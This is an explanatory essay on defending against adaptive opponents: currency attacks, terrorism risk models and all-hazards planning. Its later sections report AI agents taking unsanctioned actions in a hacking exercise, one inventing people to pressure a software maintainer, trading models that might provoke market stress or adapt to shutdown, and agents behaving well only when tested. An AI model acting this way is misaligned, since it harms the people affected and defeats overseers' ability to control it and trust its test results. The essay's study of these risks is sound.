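Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, tried to explain the timing of currency attacks. Like Obstfeld, they divide economies into three zones. In the weakest, the government will drop the peg even if nobody attacks. In the strongest, speculators could force it to drop the peg, but the currency would fall too little to cover their costs. The zone in between is "ripe for attack", and the outcome there depends on what speculators expect of one another.

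This is only true if all speculators see exactly the same facts and know that they do. Morris and Shin instead gave each speculator a slightly different estimate of the economy's strength. Suppose estimates can be wrong by up to 0.01, and mine is 0.30 above the weakest zone. I know that the economy is outside that zone. Other speculators' estimates may be up to 0.02 below mine, but that is still high enough for me to know that they know it too. Each further level ("they know that others know") reduces the margin by another 0.02, and at the sixteenth level the reasoning fails. So it is never common knowledge that the peg can survive, even when every speculator privately knows that it can.

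This small doubt is enough to leave only one outcome for each state of the economy. Speculators attack if their estimate is below a certain threshold and hold if it is above. When the errors are very small, a speculator whose estimate is exactly at the threshold thinks the attack has an even chance of succeeding. The gain from a successful attack at the threshold must therefore be twice the cost of attacking. If it costs 5 cents to attack a currency pegged at $1, speculators attack when the currency would trade at 90 cents or less without the peg. If the cost rises to 6 cents, they attack at 88 cents or less.

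In this model, news that contains no information about the economy can still set off an attack if it makes speculators unsure what others believe. Morris and Shin recommend that governments respond with prominent public announcements. They argue that America's $40 billion rescue package for Mexico, after the peso crisis of 1994, worked more because it was so public than because of its size, but they do not test this interpretation. In their model, restoring common knowledge in the middle zone also makes both outcomes possible again, so an announcement has to convince people that the peg will hold as well as give them all the same information.

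Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2001), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, added one large trader to the model. Speculators have 1 unit of money in total, and the peg falls if the amount used in the attack at least equals the economy's strength. If attacking costs 40% of the gain from a successful attack and all the traders are small and well informed, the peg falls whenever strength is below 0.6. If one trader controls 30% of the money, has much better information than the rest and trades unseen, the threshold rises to 0.72. If the large trader's information is much worse than the small traders', the threshold stays at 0.6.

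Whether small traders can see the large trader move matters much more than how much money it controls. If the large trader is much better informed and they see it move first, they copy it, and its share of the money no longer affects the result. When it attacks, the threshold rises to almost 1, so the peg falls wherever a joint attack could break it. When it holds back, the small traders do too, and even a weak peg survives. Corsetti and colleagues point out that this assumes the large trader profits from a devaluation. A pension fund with large investments in the country would rather avoid one, and its presence could make attacks less likely.

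The evidence from actual crises is mixed. Corsetti and colleagues report that an international study group could not agree on whether large traders were pivotal in the Asian crisis of 1997, and that an earlier International Monetary Fund study found that hedge funds had followed other investors rather than leading them.

### Hong Kong in August 1998

Hong Kong's authorities beat a speculative attack by responding in a way the speculators had not expected. The city pegged its dollar to the US dollar under a system that worked almost automatically. When people sold Hong Kong dollars, the money supply shrank and interest rates rose, which made further selling expensive. Everyone knew this rule, and some hedge funds tried to profit from it by betting on a fall in the Hang Seng share index and then selling Hong Kong dollars. They would gain on the currency if the peg broke and on the index if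 it held, because interest rates would jump and shares would fall.

Between 14 and 28 August, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority bought index futures and about HK$118 billion (US$15 billion) of shares. The index rose nearly 18%, from about 6,660 to 7,829, which hurt those who had bet on a fall. The peg held, and in September the authority changed its rules so that sales of the currency would have less effect on interest rates.

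The surprise worked because the funds had bet on how the government would respond. Hong Kong's government was known for leaving markets alone, and the funds assumed that it would defend the currency only in the usual way. After they had committed their money, the government bought shares, which undermined the part of their trade that could profit even if the peg held. With advance notice, the funds could have closed their positions or looked for a trade the plan did not cover. Still, the purchases were probably not the only reason the defence succeeded. Russia defaulted on 17 August, and in September the near-collapse of the American fund Long-Term Capital Management pushed hedge funds to cut their bets around the world. The intervention also had drawbacks, since the government was left with large stakes in the city's biggest companies and could not expect to surprise anyone in the same way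 again.

Mexico and Hong Kong seem to call for opposite policies because the governments were trying to influence people in different positions. A public promise helps with investors who would prefer to stay invested if they were sure others would too, while secrecy helps against opponents who have already bet on what the government will do.

### When the opponent wants the damage

Many financial rescue tools work best when nobody uses them. In the two-trader game, a government with reserves of 10 could announce a credit line of 3. The traders' 12 units could no longer exhaust the total, neither would sell, and the government would never draw on the credit. A deposit guarantee does the same for the bank in the first section. (Rescues can also encourage reckless behaviour, which is known as moral hazard.)

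Central banks have extended this approach beyond banks. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened a standing facility to lend to institutions such as pension funds and insurers when the government bond market is severely disrupted, a step its Financial Policy Committee welcomed (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings on 4 and 8 April*, 2025). A fund that knows it can borrow has less reason to sell its bonds before others do. Trading halts also work partly on expectations, because they give people time to find out whether a price is falling because of real news or only because others are selling.

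Each of these tools makes running or attacking less profitable, which does not discourage an opponent who wants the damage itself. Morris and Shin call a peg in their strongest zone stable because attacking it does not pay, although speculators have enough money to break it. In the two-trader game with reserves of 10, suppose the devaluation would be 10% instead of 50%. If both traders sell, each gains 0.5 and pays 1, so traders who want profit leave the peg alone. Two saboteurs with the same money could break it at a total loss of 1, and might accept that loss.

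Against a saboteur, a backstop has to be large enough to absorb the attack, and the government has to expect to use it. If a saboteur sells 6 units against reserves of 20, the peg survives but the reserves fall to 14. The government must also consider what else could drain them, because a saboteur can also attack outside the market. Breaking into a payment system might do more harm for less money.

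Guarantees keep more of their value, because a saboteur often needs other people to do most of the damage. Someone who spreads a false rumour about a bank relies on its depositors to panic. A guarantee has no effect on that person, but depositors who trust it leave their money in the bank. It does not help depositors who cannot reach their money because an attacker has shut down the bank's computers.

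An attacker who wants to stop a market from working can do so by pushing the price to the threshold that triggers a trading halt. Lowering the threshold would protect investors from a sudden fall but make this attack easier.

### Trading programs that forecast the authorities

AI could make speculators better at predicting central banks. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model AI systems that decide for financial institutions whether to run from a stressed market or stay in it. As with the two traders, the best choice depends on what the others will do. The systems process information quickly and draw on common data, so they can reach the same conclusion at nearly the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that this makes crises faster and more severe. Morris and Shin's work suggests a further problem. Their model has a single outcome because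 speculators' estimates differ. AI systems that knew they were all using the same data could lose those differences, and expectations alone would again decide the outcome.

Such systems may also anticipate the response. If an exchange halts trading when prices have fallen by 10%, a program that predicts the halt may sell at 8%, before trading stops. When many programs do this, their selling triggers the halt. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, adds that AI may adapt to attempts to shut it down, and that switching it off could cause more disruption than it prevents if other systems depend on it.

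Danielsson and Uthemann also consider facilities that provide cash automatically once stress reaches a set level, since officials who have to meet first may be too slow. Publishing the rule can help against programs that seek profit, because they have little to gain by betting on a price below the one at which they know the central bank will step in. But a badly chosen rule would give them something to exploit, as the automatic rise in interest rates did in Hong Kong. Danielsson and Uthemann also recognise that some attackers want damage rather than profit.

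The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, and then act to make stress more likely. Its managers might neither intend nor notice this. Because the model would cause the damage only as a means to profit, the authorities could still stop it by removing the profit, if they had worked out where the profit came from.

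All of this comes from models and scenarios, while the events of 1992 and 1998 involved human speculators. In April 2025 the Bank of England found that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread. Firms were experimenting with it, but many markets had too little good data to train on, and where trading firms did use neural networks, a person usually remained involved. In a 2024 survey of financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures cover everything from customer service to lending, so they are weak evidence about trading in particular. The agents in AISI's hacking exercise prepared for human review without being told to, which makes it more plausible that a trading agent could anticipate a regulator, though markets are a very different setting.

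AI adoption has increased since then. Jakubowski (2026) reported in April that the Bank of England and its regulatory arm had warned about AI already in use in trading and credit assessment. But according to Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), AI does not appear to pose a fundamentally new threat to financial stability. They expect it to act through existing weaknesses, and their main concerns include malicious use, synchronised behaviour and speed.

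*Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations to test whether AI agents would react in unison, as Breeden warned they might. The simulations could also show whether agents would provoke a crisis or sell ahead of a halt, but only if the simulated agents can learn the authorities' rules and profit from causing stress.

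## Estimating risk and dividing resources when the attacker responds

Once planners have judged what kind of threat they face, they must decide how much to spend protecting each target. For floods and machine failures, they can estimate how likely each event is and how much damage it would do, then spend where the money prevents the most damage. An attacker who can see where the money went may pick a different target, so the likelihoods depend partly on the spending. American risk analysts argued about this for years after the US government tried to rank the dangers of bioterrorism in 2006.

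### Why event trees suit machines and weather

In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts divide everything that could go wrong into separate scenarios, multiply the probability of each by its consequences, and add up the results. Engineers developed the method in the 1970s to study accidents at nuclear power plants, according to briefing slides from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2008). It is most useful for severe accidents that are too rare for analysts to estimate their probability by counting past cases.

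Analysts usually lay out the scenarios as an event tree, which branches wherever there is more than one possible outcome. Suppose a plant's main cooling pump fails once in 10 years, the backup then fails to start one time in 100, and the operators then fail to restore cooling one time in 20. All three happen together about once in 20,000 years. If the accident would do $10 billion of damage, the expected loss is $500,000 a year. Engineers can estimate these rates without ever having seen the accident, by testing pumps and watching operators in drills. Real assessments can be much larger. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) mentions one of the Space Shuttle with 5,000 event trees and 2 million branches.

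Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as each one accounts for what has already happened, such as a flood that disables both pumps. The hazard must also be passive. Pumps and storms do not respond to the analysis, so the estimates remain usable after the planner acts on them.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

A 2004 presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years. For the first assessment, in 2006, the contractor Battelle built one event tree with 16 events and 74 branches. The tree ran from a terrorist group's decision to attack, through its choice of target and biological agent, to the resulting deaths. Dozens of weapons experts supplied the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*). DHS used the results to rank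 28 agents by risk.

DHS had asked for an outside review of the method. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, published in September 2008, advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The main objection was that Battelle's tree treated terrorists' decisions like pump failures. The National Research Council wanted the probability of an adversary's choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would estimate what terrorists want and can do, then work out what they would choose given the defences they can see.

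The reviewers also criticized the tree for using the same probabilities for repeated attacks, although a first attack would change almost every assumption. They faulted DHS for reporting each risk only as a share of the total, which let officials see that one agent was riskier than another, but not whether either was worth worrying about. The committee suspected that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften some stark figures.

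Parnell and colleagues, all members of the committee, used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the main objection. In their example, experts would have given al-Qaeda's choice of target and weapon small probabilities, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. The example is weaker than it seems, because an event tree's total risk is the sum over all its scenarios. Dividing attacks into finer types makes the risk of each type look small without changing the total. A low estimate for that particular attack might also have been reasonable beforehand.

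DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism in its own technical review. It admitted one mathematical error, which had not affected the results, and pointed out that a simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings. Its intelligence analysts had considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning when they estimated the probabilities. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had defended this approach at a meeting in 2007. DHS also criticised the alternatives for assuming that terrorists know which choices would do the most damage, when the US government's own models could not always predict that. It argued that the relevant measure was how much damage terrorists expected to do, and that nobody had data on this.

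DHS had also asked Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt to poll seven leading risk experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for analysing terrorism, and the two with reservations wanted to add other methods, not replace the trees. This is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because Ezell and von Winterfeldt were asking about their own conclusions and some of the experts were unfamiliar with the assessment. In public DHS was more conciliatory, and in October 2008 it promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Banks (2008), a statistician on the committee, thought DHS had not had good value from Battelle.

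Pollock is right that an analyst can take a terrorist's intelligence into account when estimating how likely an attack is today. But DHS also wanted the assessment to guide its spending on defences, and each possible defence would change the estimate. Analysts would need new probabilities for every option, so they would still have to predict how the terrorists would respond.

### Probabilities as a baseline

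Ezell and colleagues, who included the assessment's programme manager, Steven Bennett, published a fuller defence in 2010. They argued that a probability is only a measure of belief, and that officials already act on such beliefs about adversaries but usually express them vaguely. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When State Department staff asked what that meant, Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, gave odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, far higher than they had assumed. Kent asked his co-authors what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

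Ezell and colleagues also accept that terrorists adapt. They propose estimating the probabilities of attacks based on today's defences and today's terrorists, then reassessing them whenever the defences change. Analysts can often judge which of two attacks is more likely even if they cannot give the absolute probability of either. For example, they may agree that a bomb that scatters radioactive material from a hospital is more likely than a homemade nuclear weapon. Since nobody can be sure whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues suggest showing officials the old and new estimates side by side.

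This is a good argument for using numbers. A baseline is useful for describing the present situation but less useful for choosing between defences, because a planner who reassesses only after spending the money finds out too late that the attackers have moved to another target.

### Estimates that change what they measure

Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagine that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and that terrorists find out the ranking. The terrorists might avoid the top two attacks, because the defenders will be ready, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. They would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong. If the terrorists instead had no idea which attacks would work and simply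 chose the one that the experts thought most likely to succeed, the ranking would be right only because they followed it, and a random list would have been just as accurate.

Secrecy prevents both problems, but attackers can still do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can spend the whole budget on defending against one plan, which would save 900,000 of them if the attacker used that plan, or split it and save 800,000 whichever plan the attacker used. An attacker who can learn nothing more will choose B. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 480,000.

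Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000:

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

The defender knows the same things about the two plans in both cases, but the best defence differs because of what the attacker will know on the day.

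An attacker who can research both plans fully attacks only when one of them will work, so the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker has to guess. Brown and Cox say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker is fully informed, because 28% of the time neither plan will work and there will be no attack. They are right that full research reduces the number of attacks, but it increases the expected harm. Anything that makes research easier for attackers, as AI tools may, makes the defender worse off in this example.

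Historical records can also mislead. In a third example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so strengthening the defence against A looks sensible. The table separates the attackers by skill.

| Attackers | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

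Type B is about twice as easy for both groups. It looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the B attempts. If a stronger defence against A drives the elite attackers to B, more attacks will succeed. Brown and Cox invented these figures and do not explain why the elite attackers kept choosing the harder method, but real defenders often have only the totals.

Brown and Cox recommend that planners hedge by listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what they know, including what an attacker might find out, and choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst of those cases.

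### Two sites and one budget

An example shows what a defender gives up by hedging and when hedging is worthwhile. An attack on site A would cause a loss of 100, and an attack on site B a loss of 60. Spending the whole budget on one site cuts its loss by 80%, and spending part of the budget cuts the loss proportionally. 70% of past events happened at A.

A planner who expects attacks to follow past patterns will guard A. This reduces the loss from an attack on A to 20, so the expected loss is $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 60 = 32$. But an attacker who sees that A is guarded will strike B, causing a loss of 60.

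To hedge, the planner can make the two sites equally attractive. If a share $x$ of the budget goes to A, the losses are equal when

$$100(1 - 0.8x) = 60\bigl(1 - 0.8(1 - x)\bigr),$$

which gives $x = 0.6875$. With 68.75% of the budget at A, the loss is 45 wherever the attack comes. (Guarding A fully on a random 68.75% of days, and B on the others, would give the same expected loss if the attacker could not see the day's choice.)

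| Defence | Expected loss if events follow the past | Loss if the attacker sees the defence and maximises damage |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at A | 32 | 60 |
| Everything at B | 73.6 | 100 |
| 68.75% at A | 45 | 45 |

Compared with guarding A, hedging therefore raises the expected loss by 13 if the threat is passive and lowers it by 15 if the threat is strategic. If the chance of facing a strategic attacker is $q$, guarding A has an expected loss of $32 + 28q$, which exceeds the 45 from hedging once $q$ is above about 46%. No other split does better than both of these choices for any $q$.

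The 46% threshold does not depend on how well the protection works, as long as full protection cuts losses by at least 40%. If it cut them by 50% instead of 80%, the downside and the benefit of hedging would shrink by the same proportion. If it cut them by less than 40%, A would be the worse place for an attack even when fully guarded, and the whole budget should go there. The historical record matters much more. The threshold falls to 37.5% if 60% of past events happened at A, and rises to about 58% if 90% did.

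The example also leaves out deterrence. Suppose the attacker gains as much as the defender loses, and an attack costs the attacker 50. Attacking B is still worthwhile if the defender puts everything at A, but with the hedge neither site is worth attacking, so the defender loses nothing. When deterrence is possible, hedging can be right well below the 46% threshold.

### Adding a response after the attack

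The two-site example is an attacker-defender game, a model in which the defender moves first and the attacker chooses after seeing some or all of that move. Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* (2009) announced a more complete model by Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy at West Point. Parnell had chaired the National Research Council's committee.

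A defender-attacker-defender model published in 2010 has three stages. The defender first invests, for instance in vaccine stocks. The attacker then chooses an attack, and the defender responds with whatever the earlier investment made available. The model treats whether the attack works, when responders detect it and how much harm it does as random. Analysts solve the model backwards. They find the best response to each attack, then the attack that does the most damage despite that response, and finally the investment that minimizes this damage.

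Brown, Carlyle and Wood illustrate the calculation with a small example in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the 2008 review. They compare several packages of defences against three attacks. With a budget of 3, the best package leaves expected damage of 6, 8 and 7 from the three attacks before any response. One response would reduce the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each. Another would reduce the damage from the second attack by 2. The defender may not know which attack has happened, so they divide the effort equally between the two responses. The second and third attacks then do 6.5 damage each, and no other division gives a lower maximum.

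With a budget of 5, the best package in the example reduces the worst damage to 3.5. The method shows a planner what more money would buy, which a ranking of threats does not. It also identifies the attacks a well-informed opponent would choose against each package, so intelligence agencies know what to look for.

These calculations need a damage estimate for every combination of defence and attack. They also assume that the attacker can see the defence and work out the most damaging option. Brown and colleagues justify the assumption that the defence is visible by pointing out that a government can't hide spending on a national scale from taxpayers, and so can't hide it from terrorists. This is reasonable for vaccine stockpiles, but less so for a company that changes its security settings without announcing it.

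### Predicting the attacker with stated uncertainty

In adversarial risk analysis, an analyst advises one side by modelling how its opponent will decide, and states the uncertainty. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks, the statistician on the committee, introduced the method in 2009. Like Battelle's experts, the analyst assigns probabilities to the attacker's choices, but derives them from estimates of the attacker's aims, beliefs and abilities.

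Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, work through an example in which DHS decides whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft. The terrorists choose whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing what DHS decided. Marshals would cut a hijacking's chance of success from 80% to 10%. On a scale from 0 to 100, DHS values a safe outcome at 80 with marshals and 100 without them, since marshals are expensive. It values a successful hijacking at 0 with marshals and 10 without them.

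To estimate how likely an attempt is, the analysts describe two kinds of terrorist, one with a probability of 80% and the other 20%. For each kind, they give ranges for how much it values success and how likely it thinks success is. A computer then draws values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculates the terrorists' best choice each time. That choice is to attack in 84% of draws for the first kind and 39% for the second, which gives an overall probability of 75%. At that probability, the expected value for DHS is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

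One input, the terrorists' choice, is difficult to estimate because it depends on whether they expect marshals, which depends on what they think DHS expects them to do, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until they run out of information. Then they treat the remaining possibilities as equally likely and check whether the answer depends on that assumption.

Standard game theory avoids the endless chain by assuming that both sides' aims and beliefs are common knowledge. In some versions each side keeps some facts private, but both must still agree on how likely the possible facts are. Rios and Rios Insua find this unrealistic for counterterrorism, where both sides try to conceal what they know. The table compares the assumptions.

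| Method | What the attacker knows | What the defender knows about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | The model leaves this out, though experts may allow for it | How likely each attack is, given today's defences |
| Defender-attacker-defender model | The defence, and how much damage each attack would do | The attacker's aims and options |
| Standard game theory | The defender's aims and beliefs, or how likely the possible ones are | The same about the attacker, and both sides know this |
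| Adversarial risk analysis | Whatever the defender thinks likely | A range of possible aims, beliefs and abilities |

Adversarial risk analysis has had some practical uses. Rios and Rios Insua mention a study that applied it to a shipowner's decisions about Somali pirates, and *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* applies it to monitoring the internet.

### Where the attacker's goals come from

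Both kinds of model replace guesses about what the attacker will do with guesses about what the attacker wants and can do. One chapter of the National Research Council's 2008 review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, assumes that attackers want to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. It cites a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence but accepts that other groups may have different priorities. It adds that if the attacker wants something else, the defender can only do better than under this assumption.

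The two-site example supports this claim but also shows its limits. The hedge prepares for the worst attacker and keeps the loss to at most 45, whatever the attacker wants. But if the attacker cares only about A, perhaps because it is a famous building, guarding A would reduce the loss from 45 to 20.

The main alternative is to use experts' estimates, which have a poor record. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to argue that experts predict the actions of political leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing. They make this argument against probabilistic risk assessment, but it also applies to adversarial risk analysis, which relies on experts for its ranges of aims and beliefs. Experts may find it easier to answer questions about aims than to predict actions, but none of these studies tests whether asking about aims gives better predictions.

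The best decision does not always depend on accurate estimates. In the marshals example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of a hijacking attempt is above about 31%. The model's estimate was 75%, and even the less aggressive kind of terrorist would attack 39% of the time. DHS could have reached the same decision without any simulation by assuming a 50% chance. Brown and Cox make the general point that more precise information has no value if it can't change the decision. It therefore makes sense to calculate the threshold first and then ask experts whether they think the true value is above or below it. In the two-site example, experts do not need to agree on a figure if all their estimates are well above 46%.

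### When the attacker is an AI system

People who use AI to attack have familiar aims, but they may know more than earlier attackers did. In 2008 DHS could reasonably object that terrorists could not work out which choices would do the most damage. AI tools can make this research quicker and reduce the skill it requires, so models that assume a well-informed attacker are more realistic than they were. In Brown and Cox's example, the attacker's research made splitting the budget the better choice.

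An AI agent that acts without instructions is harder to model because it may not be aiming to do damage. The agents in AISI's hacking exercise, for example, were trying to solve a puzzle. Such an agent goes wherever it can make progress on its task, which may be somewhere a planner left unguarded because an attack there would do little damage.

Agents in AISI's exercise took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, which can serve as a starting estimate. Ezell and colleagues would treat this as a baseline that holds only for the conditions of the exercise, so a company with different safeguards would need its own estimate. The 8% also combines several models, and one of them took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Like the totals in Brown and Cox's table, the combined figure could seriously mislead a company that uses only one of these models.

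Adversarial risk analysis can include uncertainty about an agent's aims directly. Suppose sites A and B are two computer systems, and a security team considers three ways in which an agent might cause trouble. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent will make ordinary mistakes, which follow the historical pattern. There is a 30% chance that it will go through whichever system has less protection, and a 20% chance that it will want data held only on A. The expected loss from guarding A is

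$$0.5 \times 32 + 0.3 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 20 = 38,$$

compared with 45 for the hedge, so the team should guard A. But if the chances of ordinary mistakes and of seeking the less protected system are 20% and 60%, guarding A has an expected loss of 46.4 and is no longer the best choice. The team's decision depends on percentages that it has largely made up.

Defenders can run an AI system many times, an advantage they never had over terrorists. Adversarial risk analysis simulates attackers with imagined aims. A security team could instead test the actual agent against several defences and count how often it takes each action. AISI's 122 runs are a small sample of such behaviour, and the Bank of England's simulations of trading agents could provide another. These observations can replace some of the experts' guesses, though developers often release new models, and each one needs new tests.

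These counts are reliable only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them will produce a reassuringly low count. This is a version of the problem Brown and Cox describe, in which the attacker acts on information that the defender does not know the attacker has. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

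Planners can hedge against the worst case without knowing the agent's aims, because the loss in the two-site example is 45 whatever the agent wants. But they need a complete list of targets. If they have overlooked a third site where an attack would cause a loss of 70, an agent that finds it will do more damage than it could at A or B. AI agents may be good at finding such gaps. One of AISI's agents invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer, and few planners would have listed that as a way in. Part of the budget should go to searching for missing targets and to measures that work without a list, such as account limits.

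## Deciding what one plan for all hazards can cover

Even a careful list of threats and targets will miss some emergencies. All-hazards planning is meant to help with these too, because a family whose house has burned down needs somewhere to sleep whether the cause was lightning or arson. The same preparations should help after an AI-driven attack that nobody foresaw, unless the attacker also interferes with the response.

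### The case for one plan

A column in Government Technology describes "all hazards" planning as working out which hazards most threaten a community and giving those priority. Many emergency managers take the term to mean planning for every possible event, which no town could afford. In the column's account, planners also build up the functions that most disasters require, such as warning, evacuation and sheltering, on the assumption that each works in much the same way every time.

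FEMA's guidance turns this into a six-step cycle. Planners assess the risks, estimate what capabilities they would need, build or maintain those capabilities, write plans for using them, test them and review the results. The written plan usually has a base section on who is in charge, with annexes for particular functions and particular hazards. Using the same functional annexes for every hazard saves a lot of work. A county with ten hazards and eight functions would need 80 sets of instructions if it planned for each hazard separately. With a shared plan it needs eight, plus ten short annexes for what is specific to each hazard.

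The approach has also worked for events nobody had planned for. In 1980, when thousands of Cuban refugees crossed to Florida by boat, the year-old FEMA had to set up a centre to process them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA’s Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), FEMA deployed eleven times in 2022 and 2023 to incidents that had no presidential disaster declaration. Deanne Criswell, a former head of FEMA, attributed this to the agency's skill at getting other agencies to work together.

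American disaster law is less flexible than FEMA's staff. Besides natural disasters, it covers fires, floods and explosions "regardless of cause", so a fire set by an arsonist can qualify. An AI agent that wiped a payment network's records would cause none of these. The president could still ask FEMA to coordinate the response, but the aid that comes with a disaster declaration might not be available.

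### When someone wants the response to fail

To sort the functions, planners can ask whether responders would do a job differently if they knew that someone wanted it to fail. For several of the largest jobs, the answer is mostly no:

- **Shelter:** people need beds, food and toilets for as long as they cannot go home.
- **Medical care:** a burn needs the same treatment whoever lit the fire. Doctors may have to identify a poison, but not the poisoner's motive.
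- **Logistics:** the number of people affected determines how much water and fuel to deliver.
- **Command:** a list of who decides, and who takes over if that person is missing, works for any cause.
- **Continuity of government:** a ministry that can work from a second site can cope with either a flood or a bomb at the first.

An opponent can still attack a hospital or a water truck, so these functions may need guards and offline records, but the work itself stays the same. Four other functions change more.

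| Function | What an opponent changes | Adjustment | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual aid (neighbours lend crews and equipment) | One emergency can draw help away from the next, or an attack can hit every neighbour that uses the same software | Hold some crews back | Less help for the first emergency |
| Staging areas (where responders gather before deployment) | A known gathering point is a target | Prepare several sites and choose on the day | Slower assembly |
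| Public information | The attacker reads it too | Decide beforehand which details to withhold | People know less about their own risk |
| Deciding that the danger is over | The attacker can wait quietly | Require evidence that the way in is closed | Longer restrictions |

Suppose ten towns have two fire crews each and agree that, if one has a large fire, the others will each send a crew. The first town then has 11 crews and the others have one each. If each of the other nine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large fire that day, the chance of a second one is about 0.9%, and the agreement is sensible. An arsonist can make a second fire almost certain, and the town where it starts will have a single crew. If four of the nine towns hold back their spare crews, the first fire gets seven crews instead of 11, but a second one can get five. (Hurricanes also strike neighbouring towns together, so some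 mutual aid agreements already allow for this.)

Of the three shared functions in the Government Technology column, only sheltering is clearly the same whether or not the harm is intended. Warnings are public, so an attacker can see them too. Evacuation is partly affected, because it uses the same buses and routes in either case, but an attacker could raise a false alarm to empty a building.

### How American doctrine has swung

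US policy has shifted between planning for enemies and planning for all hazards. President Carter gave FEMA responsibility for both disasters and civil defence in 1979. The attacks of September 2001 turned much of the government's attention to terrorism. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) shows this change in budget requests for protecting power grids, pipelines and similar systems. The last request before the attacks was $2.6 billion, of which less than 0.5% overlapped with counterterrorism. Two years later the request was $12.2 billion, and officials had largely redefined the work as counterterrorism.

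Planners of that period also wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the government used these to derive a list of the capabilities the country should have. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this emphasis skewed the list towards terrorism, and that the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed. If every disaster required the same functions, the choice of scenarios would have mattered much less.

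However, a script about terrorists does not by itself prepare responders for a thinking opponent. If the attackers do nothing after the bomb explodes, the responders face a passive hazard. They learn about blast injuries and collapsed buildings, but not about an attacker who watches where the ambulances go.

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, when public fear of terrorism had already faded. The share of Americans who told the pollster Gallup that terrorism was the country's most important problem fell from 46% just after the 2001 attacks to 6% to 8% by late 2005. In 2006, a government task force argued for resilience, meaning the ability to keep services running when parts of a system fail, partly because nobody could protect every target and attackers could find ways round the protection. A power grid that can keep running after losing any one substation is safer against storms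 and gives a saboteur less to gain from destroying one. A presidential directive of 2013 made "all hazards" the official approach to infrastructure, although its 2024 replacement again put more emphasis on protecting particular assets.

President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (March 2025) gave officials 180 days to recommend how infrastructure policy could "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach", and 240 days to make similar recommendations for disaster preparedness and response. The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not explain how the two approaches differ. All-hazards planners often already estimate likelihood, vulnerability and consequences.

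The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), which was meant to fill in the details, came out in June 2026, a year late. It says the all-hazards approach has "reached the limit of its utility". It objects to the rising cost of disasters, states' dependence on federal money, and plans for isolated emergencies that do not help when whole systems fail. These complaints are reasonable, but none is about opponents who adapt, so the strategy does not settle whether responding to such opponents requires a separate plan.

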